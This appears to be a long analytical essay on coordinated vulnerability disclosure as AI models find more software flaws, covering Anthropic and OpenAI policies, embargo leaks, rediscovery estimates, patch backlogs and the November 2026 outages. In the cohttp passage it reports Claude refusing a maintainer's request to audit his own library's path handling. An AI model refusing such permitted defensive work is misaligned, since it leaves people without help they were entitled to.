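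Anthropic will negotiate deadlines separately for flaws in critical infrastructure, flaws in other software that is hard to update, and flaws that require a change to an internet standard. The new limits also do not apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, its free scanning service for open-source projects. Zorz (2026) notes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the company did not name a deadline for these. Many reports may therefore have no deadline, since nearly two thirds of those Anthropic had sent to maintainers by early November had skipped the outside firms, though its own staff may have looked at some of them.

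### One flaw under both timetables

The invented compression library in the earlier example lacks a length check, a high-severity flaw with a score of 7.8. Suppose a Claude model finds the flaw, a person confirms it, and the library's volunteer maintainer needs 40 days to release a patch.

| Step | Old timetable | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic brings in a coordinator if the maintainer is silent | Day 30 | Day 15 |
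| Deadline | Day 90 | Day 30 |
| Deadline with the 14-day extension | Day 104 | Day 44 |
| Maintainer releases the patch | Day 40 | Day 40 |
| Full technical details, 45 or 30 days after the patch | Day 85 | Day 70 |

Under the old timetable, the volunteer finishes with 50 days to spare. Under the new one, she needs to ask Anthropic for an extension before day 30. If she gets it, she releases the patch four days before the extended deadline. If she doesn't ask, because she is on holiday or doesn't know she can, Anthropic publishes on day 30 and the library's users are exposed for ten days without a fix. Had she rated the flaw medium, she would have had 45 days and wouldn't have needed an extension.

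If attackers were already using the flaw, she would have seven days under both the old and new rules, or 14 with the extension, and her patch would be far too late.

Project Zero's fix times suggest how common the unlucky case could be. Vendors fixed 29 of those 57 flaws within 44 days, so about half would have missed even the extended limit. That probably overstates the problem, because those vendors had a 90-day deadline and no reason to finish in 30. Anthropic also expects its candidate patches to save maintainers time. But most of the slow vendors on Google's list are large companies with paid security teams, and many of the projects Anthropic scans have no such teams.

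### OpenAI's open-ended policy

OpenAI has no standard deadline. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), which introduced its policy, called this choice "intentionally developer-friendly". OpenAI expected its models to find more bugs, including more complicated ones that could take longer to fix properly. Anthropic also expected models to find many more bugs, but concluded that maintainers should get less time. Both may be right about some flaws. A long embargo makes little sense for a missing length check that any good model can spot, but may be necessary for a design mistake that runs through a whole protocol.

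Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer reviews each automated finding before the company reports it, and OpenAI usually publishes only with the maintainer's explicit consent. It may publish without consent if there is credible evidence of attacks, if the maintainer can't be reached or isn't acting with "appropriate diligence", or if the law or the public interest requires it. It may also report a flaw to CISA or a similar body instead of the maintainer. OpenAI reserves the right to depart from any part of the policy.

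This arrangement is easier than Anthropic's on a volunteer with a full inbox, but it leaves OpenAI alone to decide when a vendor has been too slow. Without a set deadline, a vendor that wants to stall is under less pressure to act, and outsiders have no date by which to judge whether OpenAI has waited too long.

### The PHP flaws and the five stages

The biggest test of OpenAI's approach so far involved PHP, the programming language that by some estimates runs more than 70% of websites. In June 2026 OpenAI started a programme with the security firm Trail of Bits to help open-source projects find and fix flaws. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the programme pairs the company's most capable security models with human reviewers to avoid adding to maintainers' workload. In August researchers in the programme from the security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw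 in PHP.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* post of 21 October describes the two months that followed. PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes and ran the release, while OpenAI, the cloud security company Wiz, Cloudflare and others prepared protections. Wiz had independently found both flaws that the release fixed, which counts against long embargoes. The embargo held almost to the end. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, calls the work up to that point a model for others in some ways, but reports that the process broke down at release. Many sites went offline in advance to be safe, and companies around the world rushed to install the patch.

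*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes the five-stage procedure that OpenAI then proposed for critical flaws in widely used software. First, maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, write a fix, and use strong models to look for ways around it. Second, a few organisations get early notice, such as a hosting company that needs to test a workaround or a security vendor that can write filters to block the attack. Governments are told third. Fourth, once the fix and release date are firm, the maintainers tell more distributors and operators. Fifth, after the release, everyone involved publishes guidance and helps people install the patch.

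Telling each new group about a flaw makes a leak more likely, so the order matters. OpenAI would weigh how many others an organisation protects, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can keep a secret. The maintainers make the final decision. Participants get only the information their job requires, which might be a list of suspicious log entries or a working exploit. Everyone would reconsider the disclosure date if attackers began using the flaw, it leaked, a public code change revealed it, or the fix stalled.

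These stages specify what to do and in what order, but not how fast. OpenAI asked maintainers and operators how long the windows should be, and how to balance early warnings against the risk of leaks. PHP took about two months, longer than Anthropic's usual maximum of 44 days. Anthropic's policy lets it adjust a deadline for an exceptionally complex fix, but in a case like this it would have to make that exception for the kind of flaw where rediscovery does the most damage.

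### What Glasswing partners may pass on

Anthropic's 30-day and 45-day periods apply to flaws that Anthropic finds. Project Glasswing partners do much of the searching with Mythos Preview, and a different arrangement covers their findings.

At first partners had to keep what they found inside the programme. According to Quartz, Anthropic said the partners had asked for confidentiality because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and about becoming targets if attackers knew they were taking part. But a large bank could learn of a flaw in software that hundreds of small banks also used and be unable to warn them. In May 2026 Anthropic changed the terms to let partners disclose their membership and share findings, tools and code with regulators, industry groups, maintainers or the public, as long as they follow normal disclosure practice.

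The change came around the time Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others". He also encouraged OpenAI and other competitors to adopt a similar approach.

The new terms, as Quartz describes them, allow partners to share findings but don't require it. A partner that finds a flaw in somebody else's software can report it, or can protect its own systems and keep quiet. Banks with access to Mythos Preview have passed findings to community and regional banks that lack it. But normal disclosure practice doesn't specify a number of days, and nobody outside the programme can count the findings that partners chose to keep to themselves.

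### What a published hash can prove

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of hashes for its own findings, like those it published when it announced Mythos Preview. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. Anthropic uses SHA-3-512, which produces 512 bits, usually written as 128 characters. The same text always gives the same string, but changing one letter changes the string completely. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string, or to find a second text with the same string.

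Suppose that on 3 March a company finds the missing length check. It writes a paragraph naming the library, the faulty function and a file that triggers the crash, runs the paragraph through the hash function, and publishes only the resulting string. Attackers learn nothing from the string. On 10 June, after the patch, the company publishes the paragraph, and anyone can hash it and check whether the result matches the string. A match shows that the company had exactly this paragraph on 3 March, so it can't have raised the severity afterwards or claimed a flaw it heard about from somebody else in May.

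Publishing a hash is less safe when the hidden text is short. If the text were only "buffer overflow in curl", an outsider could hash a few thousand likely phrases and look for a match. The usual remedy is to add random characters to the text before hashing and reveal them along with it.

A matching hash doesn't show that the flaw is real or that the maintainer ever got the report. According to Anthropic, the "date committed" in its ledger comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. A sceptic should therefore trust only the date when an outside party, such as a web archive, first recorded the entry.

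The ledger also can't prove that Anthropic has reported everything. If the company in the example had found three flaws and hashed only two, both entries would open correctly in June, and nothing in the ledger would point to the third. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic's ledger had 7,349 entries, while its models had produced 37,966 candidates. Most of the difference arises because the company lists only findings that it has reported or plans to report, and it hasn't had time to check the rest. But the ledger would look the same if Anthropic were holding some findings back. Ruling that out would take an auditor who could see the output of the scans.

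Withdrawals leave a smaller gap. When Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash and its date stay visible, but the company never has to reveal the finding if it hasn't already. Many of these withdrawn entries will be duplicates, but outsiders can't tell which.

### The findings that stayed secret past 90 days

Garrity reviewed the ledger for VulnCheck about three weeks after it opened. Anthropic had not published ten findings that were already past its own 90-day limit, and another 168 would reach the limit within a month. The number of fixed findings had stayed at 27 since the ledger opened. The ledger also lacked CVE-2026-4747, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and the only CVE record Anthropic had cited when it announced Glasswing. Garrity called the ledger a meaningful first step and said the next 30 days would show whether it was a genuine commitment.

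He also noticed that several entries had been patched before Anthropic reported them. The startup AISLE, for example, had found a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report, which shows how quickly a private finding can become outdated.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered Garrity directly. It has since dealt with some of his complaints, and by November CVE-2026-4747 was on its list. The closest Anthropic came to a reply about the overdue findings was in its 16 November announcement, where it acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity reports were more than 90 days old and still unpublished. It is giving those maintainers 30 more days and will start publishing the reports on its dashboard on 1 January 2027. It didn't say how many reports were overdue or why it had held them.

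Anthropic's decision not to publish flaws that had passed its 90-day deadline is defensible. The old policy allowed exceptions, and publishing an unpatched flaw in a volunteer project could have hurt its users. But Anthropic did not announce the exceptions, so maintainers could reasonably conclude that the deadline was soft, while users got neither a patch nor a warning. Google's six overdue flaws at least appear on a public list that names each product. If Anthropic treats the 30-day limit as it treated the 90-day one, the shorter limit will change little. If it does publish on time, some maintainers who had learned to ignore the limit will find in February 2027 that it is enforced.

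## Whether keeping a flaw secret still protects users

Anthropic shortened its deadlines to 30 and 45 days partly because it sees more rediscovery, but it hasn't published a rate. Users are also at risk after a patch is released. If attackers can build an attack from the patch within hours and users take a week to install it, many users get the fix too late, even though the embargo gave the maintainer time to write it.

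### How likely rediscovery is

Assume that other people find a particular flaw at a constant average rate λ (lambda) per year. On any one day, the chance that nobody finds it is slightly below 1. The chance that it stays secret for many days is that number multiplied by itself once for each day, which comes to e^(−λT) for a period of T years. So the chance that someone finds the flaw within T is

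1 − e^(−λT)

and λ is −ln(1 − p), where p is the chance over one full year.

In 2017, before language models could find vulnerabilities, two research groups made very different estimates of the chance that someone else would find a secret flaw within a year. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, studied about 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had held at some point between 2002 and 2016, and checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public. The flaws went almost seven years on average before becoming public, and outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of a stockpile within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris instead counted duplicate discoveries among more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in software such as Chrome, Firefox and Android, and put the chance of rediscovery within a year at 15 to 20%.

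Both estimates could be right, since they describe different flaws. Ablon and Bogart's flaws came from professionals who wanted them to last, and they could count a rediscovery only if somebody made it public. Herr and colleagues looked at software that many people search for flaws to earn bounties, often with similar fuzzers. An embargo on a popular open-source project is closer to the second case. But the formula gives a chance of rediscovery over 90 days of only 1.4% at the RAND rate and 5.4% at 20% a year, so a 90-day embargo looked fairly safe.

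By 2026 maintainers were seeing far more duplicate reports. Douglas Bagnall works on Samba, which lets computers share files across a network. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on the oss-security mailing list, Bagnall (2026) estimated that maybe a third of Samba's valid security bugs were being reported more than once. He didn't say over what period, so the last row of the table shows what his estimate would imply if a third were the chance of a duplicate report over 90 days.

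| Assumed chance of rediscovery | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year (RAND) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| 20% a year (top of the range from Herr and colleagues) | 0.4% | 1.8% | 5.4% | 20% |
| One third in 90 days (Samba) | 3% | 13% | 33% | 81% |

On that reading, cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 would lower the chance of rediscovery from 33% to about 13%. The real benefit is probably smaller, because the formula assumes that discoveries are spread evenly over time. Herr and colleagues found that about a fifth of their Android flaws had a second finder within 90 days, several times what a steady 20% a year would give. Discoveries made with AI seem to be bunched even more closely. According to *Security bugs*, the guide to reporting flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), flaws found with AI tend to reach the security team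 from several researchers at once, often on the same day. The two PHP flaws from the previous section fit this pattern. According to a timeline quoted on the programmer Willison's weblog (2026), the security company Wiz found the first on 19 August with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that the firm Calif was using on PHP the same month.

If most second finders discover a flaw within days of the first, users already face most of the risk by the time the maintainer opens the report. A 30-day limit would then protect users only a little better than a 90-day one, and its main benefit would come from getting the maintainer to work faster.

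### From friendly duplicates to attackers

Duplicate reports are an imperfect guide to what attackers know. An attacker who finds a flaw in Samba doesn't report it, so the count leaves out the people an embargo is meant to guard against. On the other hand, many reporters point the same few models at the same famous projects, probably with similar instructions, soon after a new model comes out, so they will duplicate one another's findings more often than those of a criminal who wants to get into one particular company. A criminal who does find the flaw still has to turn it into an attack worth carrying out.

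We can account for this in the formula by guessing how many attackers there are per reporter. Suppose one attacker finds a flaw for every ten people who would report it. The attackers' rate is then a tenth of the reporters' rate, so the 90-day figure falls from a third to 4%, and the 30-day figure is 1.3%. With as many attackers as reporters, the figures are 33% and 13%. I expect the true ratio to differ a lot between projects, and a maintainer cannot observe it during the embargo. Once the flaw is public, companies can search their old logs for earlier attempts to use it, at least if attackers reach it over a network.

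Indirect evidence comes from VulnCheck, which keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reported that attackers had used 29% of the 884 flaws added in 2025 on or before the day the CVE record appeared, up from 23.6% in 2024. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) put the share at 23.4% of 495 for the first half of 2026. That is about 116 flaws in six months, compared with 256 in all of 2025. If AI had given attackers many more embargoed flaws to use, one would expect the monthly number to rise, but it fell slightly.

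This is encouraging but not conclusive. Evidence of an attack often surfaces months later, so the count for early 2026 will grow, and a careful attacker with a good zero-day tries not to be noticed. Garrity also found that attackers had used only 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. But researchers had found and reported most of those 1,061, so the figure mainly shows that attackers are no more drawn to AI-found flaws than to others once they are public.

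### What a public fix gives away

Attackers can sometimes work out a flaw from its patch before the patch is released, because open-source developers often propose and discuss changes in public. Some projects publish a security fix with a bland description and hope that nobody recognises it. A person would have to read thousands of routine changes to find the fix, but a model can read every change as it appears.

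Anil Madhavapeddy maintains cohttp, a library that OCaml programs use to serve and request web pages. In August 2026 he received a private report of a flaw, found with Claude Fable, that let a specially written address make a server hand over files from outside the folder it was supposed to serve. According to *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026), he then asked Claude to look for problems in how the library handled file paths, but it refused because he wasn't part of Project Glasswing. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, did the same task. It found several related flaws and produced a working exploit against a server on his own machine in under a minute.

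Madhavapeddy then opened a public proposal for the fix so that more people could check it. Within about ten minutes, his website was receiving requests in the same pattern as the flaw. *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff* (Cornelißen, 2026) dates the proposal to 14 August. Madhavapeddy released the fixed version on 22 August, so for about eight days anyone could read the fix while users had no release to install.

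The requests that came within ten minutes have drawn the most attention, but they are the weaker evidence. Automated scanners have tried this trick on web servers for decades, so some of those requests might have come anyway, and we would need to know how many he normally gets in ten minutes. His own experiment is better evidence because he gave the model only a rough direction and it did the rest. But the experiment covered only one library and an easy kind of flaw, and a subtle fault in a browser's memory handling would probably have taken longer.

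Madhavapeddy concludes that embargoes no longer work, since a rumour is enough for an attacker with an agent. I think his evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that a leaked embargo is much worse for users than it used to be. He cites a 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues in which GPT-4 could exploit 87% of 15 known vulnerabilities when it had the public description and 7% when it didn't. Models have improved enormously since then, and a hint may now help an attacker as much as a full description did in 2024. But if hints help attackers that much, an embargo that doesn't leak still does a lot to protect users, unless attackers are already looking in the right place.

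### How quickly attacks follow

Google's threat analysts measure the average time between a patch's release and the first known attack. It fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Kutscher (2026) estimates in *M-Trends 2026* that it was −7 days in 2025. A negative number means that, on average, attacks started before there was a patch.

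The −7-day figure is a mean and covers only flaws that someone attacked, so it doesn't show that attackers now beat the patch for a typical flaw, though people often quote it that way. If attackers used nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before it, the mean would also be −7 days. AI can't have caused much of the fall, since the average had already dropped below zero by 2024. Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, writes that the company does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

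In Garrity's figures, the median time from publication of a CVE record to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The median can fall because attackers are getting faster or because they are using fewer old flaws. A better test of speed is how many new flaws they use within a month of publication. That number was about 200 in the first half of 2026, against 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025, while the number of CVE records grew by 45% from one half-year to the next. Attackers therefore used about as many new flaws as before, but a smaller share of those published.

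Rapid7 (2026), another security company, saw a sharper rise in 2025. It counted 146 newly disclosed flaws that attackers had used, up from 71 a year earlier. Its count leaves out flaws with a severity score below 7, which may explain some of the difference from VulnCheck's.

Attacks can begin within hours of an advisory. Madhavapeddy mentions marimo, a programming tool, where the first attempted attack came nine hours after the advisory, although nobody had published a proof of concept. For Langflow, which people use to build AI applications, it took 20 hours. Attackers leave the great majority of flaws alone, but maintainers can't tell in advance which ones will be attacked this quickly, so these few cases affect how everyone has to plan.

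### Treating AI-found flaws as already public

On 28 April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, an open-source developer whose projects were receiving many AI-assisted reports, asked the oss-security list whether embargoes on the flaws in such reports still had any point. He also worried that companies might train their models on the prompts of people working on secret flaws, which could help other users find them. Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, thought this a minor risk because the list accepts embargoes of at most 14 days and training a new model takes far longer. Jacob Bachmeyer argued that everyone should treat flaws found by a language model as publicly known, since another person who asks a similar question will get a similar answer. Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel developer, replied that he was increasingly doing this already (Tarreau, 2026).

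The kernel project has since made it a rule that anyone who finds a bug with the help of AI must treat the bug as public but keep the reproducer, the code that triggers it, private. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) describes the version of the rules that Linus Torvalds merged shortly before 1 December. The fix goes to the public mailing lists with a description that leaves out how to exploit the bug, and the maintainers get the full report and the reproducer privately. This speeds up the repair, because a public fix goes through automated tests and reviews that a private one skips.

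The rule makes sense for the kernel, because a great many people search it for flaws. It is less convincing as a rule for every project, since a flaw found with AI may have been easy or hard to find. Dahlman asked whether someone had found the flaw by running a small free model on a Mac Mini or Anthropic had spent tens of thousands of dollars on the search. Bachmeyer's assumption that similar questions get similar answers doesn't always hold either. For example, Mythos Preview's scan of curl in May missed most of the 18 flaws that other people had found by the next release.

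A maintainer could test whether secrecy still protects users by asking a few cheap models to find flaws in the affected code, taking care that the prompt doesn't hint at the answer. If three out of five find the flaw, an embargo is probably pointless. If none do after several tries, an embargo may still offer a good deal of protection. The test costs very little compared with a person's time, but the result would apply only to the models tried.

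People also disagree about whose work an embargo saves. Dahlman argued that dropping it doesn't get a fix written any sooner and adds interruptions, because people have to treat each public flaw as an emergency. In *Dear Open Source Developers*, Josh Bressers (2026), who writes about open-source security, considers the volunteer who writes the fix. To work in secret, the volunteer has to give up the public code repository, its automatic tests and the help of outside reviewers, and has to remember who knows what about each of several flaws. Bressers thinks embargoes mostly leak because somebody forgets one of the many steps of working in secret. He recommends dropping embargoes for lesser flaws, though he admits that his case is speculation from experience and that public flaws will cause new problems, such as big companies demanding instant fixes so that they can pass an audit.

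Bressers was writing about a change at curl. In *Daniel's week* (24 October 2026), Stenberg reported that the team had been receiving about ten new reports a day and had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities to deal with. From 26 October, curl would handle flaws rated low or medium in public and keep only high and critical ones private. This seems to me a better dividing line than the use of AI, because it limits how much users can lose if the maintainers are wrong about how likely others are to find the same flaws. It depends on the ratings being right, though, and an attacker may be able to combine two or three minor flaws into a serious attack. With the list in public, the attacker at least has to do this before the fixes arrive.

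### Valsorda's case that reports aren't special

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, taught new members that maintainers may ignore an ordinary bug report but owe an answer to someone who reports a vulnerability. His reason was that the reporter gives them an insight few people could have had and stays silent while they prepare a fix. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that neither the insight nor the silence is scarce now, because maintainers and attackers can run the same models as the reporter. The hard part is deciding which suspected flaws are real, and a stranger can't help much with that. He had recently thought that curl went too far when it stopped taking reports for a month, but then found he had no argument against it.

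Valsorda is right about a report that only passes on what a model said. Reading it takes as much effort as reading the output of one's own scan, and the maintainer can choose when to run the scan. But a report can contain more than a suspicion. In September, Anthropic's test environment let curl's team confirm a serious flaw within hours, which helped with the step Valsorda calls the bottleneck. Fewer people also have access to the models' insight than he suggests. He concedes in a footnote that not everyone can run the best models, and expects open ones to catch up in one to three months. Until then, reporters with access can tell maintainers something they couldn't have found out themselves.

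His point about silence depends on attackers being as overwhelmed as maintainers, and I think he overestimates the attackers' difficulties. A maintainer has to answer every plausible report, while an attacker can try a hundred suspected flaws on a copy of the software and use the one that works. Triage therefore takes attackers less work, which gives maintainers a strong reason to fix proven flaws quickly, whether or not they owe the reporter an answer.

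### Why coordination may matter more

Red Hat, a company that packages Linux for businesses, has been on both sides of this debate. In 2015, Red Hat's *The hidden costs of embargoes* complained that open-source projects still repaired security flaws in private, with little or no help from the community, and called for more openness. In October 2026, Fox's *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* argued on the company's behalf that AI's speed does not remove the need for a process run by people who trust one another. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026) argues that this process is still needed because, once a flaw is found, experts have to confirm it, judge its effects, write a reliable fix and tell operators how to protect themselves.

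All of this is true, but most of it supports cooperation, which people can do in public. It doesn't answer the claim that attackers already know about the flaws. Red Hat also has an interest in advance notice, since its customers pay it to have tested fixes ready, but the need is still real. When a Linux flaw called Copy Fail became known in late April 2026, Red Hat delivered its first security advisory five days later, and by 12 May customers had opened 1,132 support cases about it.

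Bagnall, who accepts that many people find the same flaws, makes the better case for coordination. He argues that if attackers can quickly turn a patch into an exploit, everyone who ships the software needs to release the patch at the same time. Suppose a distributor needs five days to build and test its own version of a fix, and attacks begin nine hours after publication, as they did with marimo. Without advance notice, the distributor's customers face attacks for more than four and a half days with no fix to install. With a week's notice, they can install the fix as soon as the flaw is public. At the Samba rate, the extra week of secrecy adds about a 3% chance that another reporter finds the flaw, and probably a smaller chance that an attacker does.

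So a short embargo that begins when the fix is ready can be worth having even where a long one isn't. The kernel's rules for bugs found without AI come close to this. The security team prefers to release a fix at once but will wait up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, only to allow for testing and large rollouts. A week's notice does more for a distributor whose customers update automatically than for one whose customers will take months anyway. Bagnall points out that some engineers seem to spend their whole careers planning upgrades to OpenStack, a system for running data centres, while their own workstations update curl without anyone noticing.

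The drawback is that more people know the secret just when it is most useful to attackers. On the evening before PHP's release, news of the flaws leaked, and Calif then mistakenly published a video of its exploit working against several targets. The firm deleted the video, but copies spread and helped other people write their own exploits. According to Willison, exploits were already circulating that night. In November, Space Rogue (2026) complained in *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research* that a security company had published details of another flaw about six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch. Space Rogue's employer, Semgrep, had used the advance notice to build protections for its customers.

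Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, compares the PHP leak with what happened to a flaw that Dan Kaminsky found in the internet's naming system in 2008. In *PHP2Shell* (2026), she expects many more such disclosures because AI-assisted researchers are all examining the same foundational code. In both 2026 cases, the secret got out within a day of release, when the most people knew it. That is a reason to tell distributors as late as they can manage, and to wait until the patch is out before telling companies that only want to publish a blog post.

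## How fast flaws can be patched

Distributors can't coordinate a release until someone has written a patch. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported more than four thousand flaws for which it knew of no patch, and it was sending new reports several times faster than maintainers were releasing fixes.

### The six stages of a patch

After someone reports a flaw, people have to understand it, write a fix, test and release it, adapt it for older versions and other products that contain the same code, and install it on every affected machine. If reports arrive faster than the slowest stage can handle them, a backlog grows at that stage, and speeding up other stages doesn't shorten it.

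| Stage | What limits it | What AI speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the report | Hours of people who know the code | Reproducing the flaw, spotting duplicates |
| Write the fix | Seldom a limit, except for design mistakes | Drafting the patch |
| Test it | The variety of systems the software runs on | Writing tests, looking for ways around the fix |
| Release it | The release calendar and the maintainer's free time | Very little |
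| Carry it to older versions and other products | Manual work that often nobody has to do | Finding versions that lack the fix, adapting the patch |
| Install it | Testing and downtime at each organisation | Listing which machines need it |

In the earlier example, the volunteer who maintains the compression library needed 40 days to release a patch. Those days might include 14 before she has a free weekend to look at the report, two to understand it, one to write the fix, five to test it and 18 waiting for the next planned release. If a model wrote the fix in ten minutes, she would finish on day 39. If she instead wrote the fix herself but published it as soon as the tests passed, she would finish on day 22. At curl, too, writing the fix takes little of the time.

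In June, FIRST, an international association of security response teams, forecast about 66,000 CVE records for 2026. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* describes human capacity as the constraint, so much so that a dip in the published count often means people were on holiday or ill. The forecasters expected roughly double the work for teams that maintain code and a steady load for teams that patch live systems. Each flaw needs its own fix, but one update can deliver hundreds of fixes, so the load on installers depends mainly on how many products they run and how often each one needs an update.

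### Anthropic's backlog

Anthropic publishes enough figures to measure one of these queues. The table compares its totals for 22 May 2026 with those for 2 November, 164 days later.

| | 22 May | 2 November | Average change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | +21.3 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 | +3.2 |
| No known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 | +18.0 |

The number of unpatched reports tripled in less than six months. If Anthropic stopped reporting flaws now and maintainers kept releasing three patches a day, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog.

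Some of the reports in this stock are recent. When reports arrive at a steady rate, the number in progress equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one takes. The vendors on Google's Project Zero list had a median fix time of 42 days. If every maintainer took 42 days, 21 reports a day would leave about 900 in progress at any moment, a fifth of the actual stock.

The figures have several weaknesses, and most make the backlog look worse than it is. Anthropic may have counted differently on the two dates, since it removed many duplicates in the autumn and the November total includes findings by all its Claude models. Some maintainers ship a fix without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic may not hear of it. No outside firm reviewed 3,225 of the reports before they went to maintainers, so some of these are probably false.

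If half of those 3,225 reports are false and maintainers have released twice as many patches as Anthropic knows about, the backlog of unpatched flaws is about 2,200 rather than 4,458. Even if all the false reports came after 22 May, maintainers would still have been receiving about 11 real reports a day and releasing between six and seven patches a day. So the backlog is probably smaller than 4,458, but under these assumptions it would still be growing.

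Maintainers had replied to 3,635 reports, or 71%. At least 3,000 reports therefore had a reply but no known patch, which suggests that the main delay comes after someone has opened the report. Projects also vary widely around the average. Anthropic's reports went to 680 projects, about seven each, and a project that clears its queue early can't help another much, because its maintainers don't know the other project's code.

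### A hundred thousand flaws in a year

On 13 November VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVE records published in 2026, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, against 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to searching with AI. VulnCheck credited Anthropic with only 442 of the records, less than half a percent, so limiting its reports would barely change the load on everyone else.

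AI probably doesn't explain the whole increase. The CVE Program has let more organisations issue identifiers, so part of the growth comes from more people filing records, as Zero Day Clock points out. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that some numbering authorities have been clearing old backlogs and that many open-source projects are getting sustained scrutiny for the first time.

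The large vendors have had to release far more fixes. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July monthly update, according to Hendrix and Faler's *Bugmageddon?* (2026), and more than 1,200 in November. Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) puts the November figure at nearly 20 times that of a year earlier. Oracle patched 1,449 flaws in July, up from 309 in the same update of 2025, according to The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026). Customers are spending more too, but few small firms could match Bank of America, which Hendrix and Faler report brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws Mythos Preview had found.

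Attackers use only a small share of these flaws. Bressers told Reuters that 1,363 of the year's 100,000 were known to have been exploited. The share has stayed at about 1.4%, which KIberblick presents as reassuring. But the total number of flaws has doubled, so the number exploited has also doubled, from about 670 to 1,400.

Other counts show smaller rises. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that Google's threat analysts counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August, against 127 in all of 2025. That pace would give about 210 for the year, two thirds more than in 2025. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used by 27 November, against 224 in 2025. VulnCheck counted 495 in the first half of the year, so if its figure of 1,363 by mid-November is right, either attacks rose sharply after June or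 the definition was broadened.

### The outages of November 2026

A patch can also break the system it is meant to protect. Between 12 and 17 November, Microsoft 365, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase, Apple and several others had serious outages, and many people blamed rushed patches. Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of the security company A Security, told Reuters that emergency patches now go into core infrastructure within hours, often without full testing, and change components that everything else depends on.

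The evidence that security patches caused these incidents is weaker than the headlines suggested. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, reviewed nine incidents in *Incidents in the news* (2026) and found explicit reports of a vulnerability patch in only one. In that case, a patch for the PHP flaws slowed a classified internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA). The FAA's problems began when work at a site in Arkansas flooded its network with connection attempts. At Workday, which runs payroll systems, a backup site wrote to the live databases. Apple blamed an internal update and JPMorgan a software bug, and either could involve a security patch. Hochstein found no details of what had failed at United Airlines, Marriott or Anthropic.

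Officials and experts disagreed about the cause of the recent tech outages. *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner blamed a rush to patch, while the research chief of Downdetector, which collects users' reports of outages, saw some coincidence and a falling trend. In *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (ABC News, 2026), Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, complained that nobody had fully explained anything.

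Rushed patching can cause outages, even if it caused only one of the nine, so every company has to choose between patching quickly and testing fully. The security company Recorded Future estimates that attackers took an average of 24 hours to exploit a vulnerability in 2026, down from 72 the year before (Carrier Management, 2026). A bank whose normal tests take a week can't finish them in a day. For a flaw that attackers are likely to exploit at once, skipping some tests may well be worth the risk of an outage. Attackers never exploit the great majority of flaws, so spending a week testing those patches adds very little risk. Treating every patch as an emergency therefore causes avoidable failures, and each failure gives managers a reason to postpone the next patch.

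### A Java flaw found in an hour

On 17 November, while some of those systems were still recovering, Calif, one of the firms that had found the PHP flaws, published details of a critical Java flaw it nicknamed Java4Shell. The flaw was in OpenJDK, the free software that most large companies use to run Java programs, specifically in its decoder for Base64, a way of writing any data as plain text.

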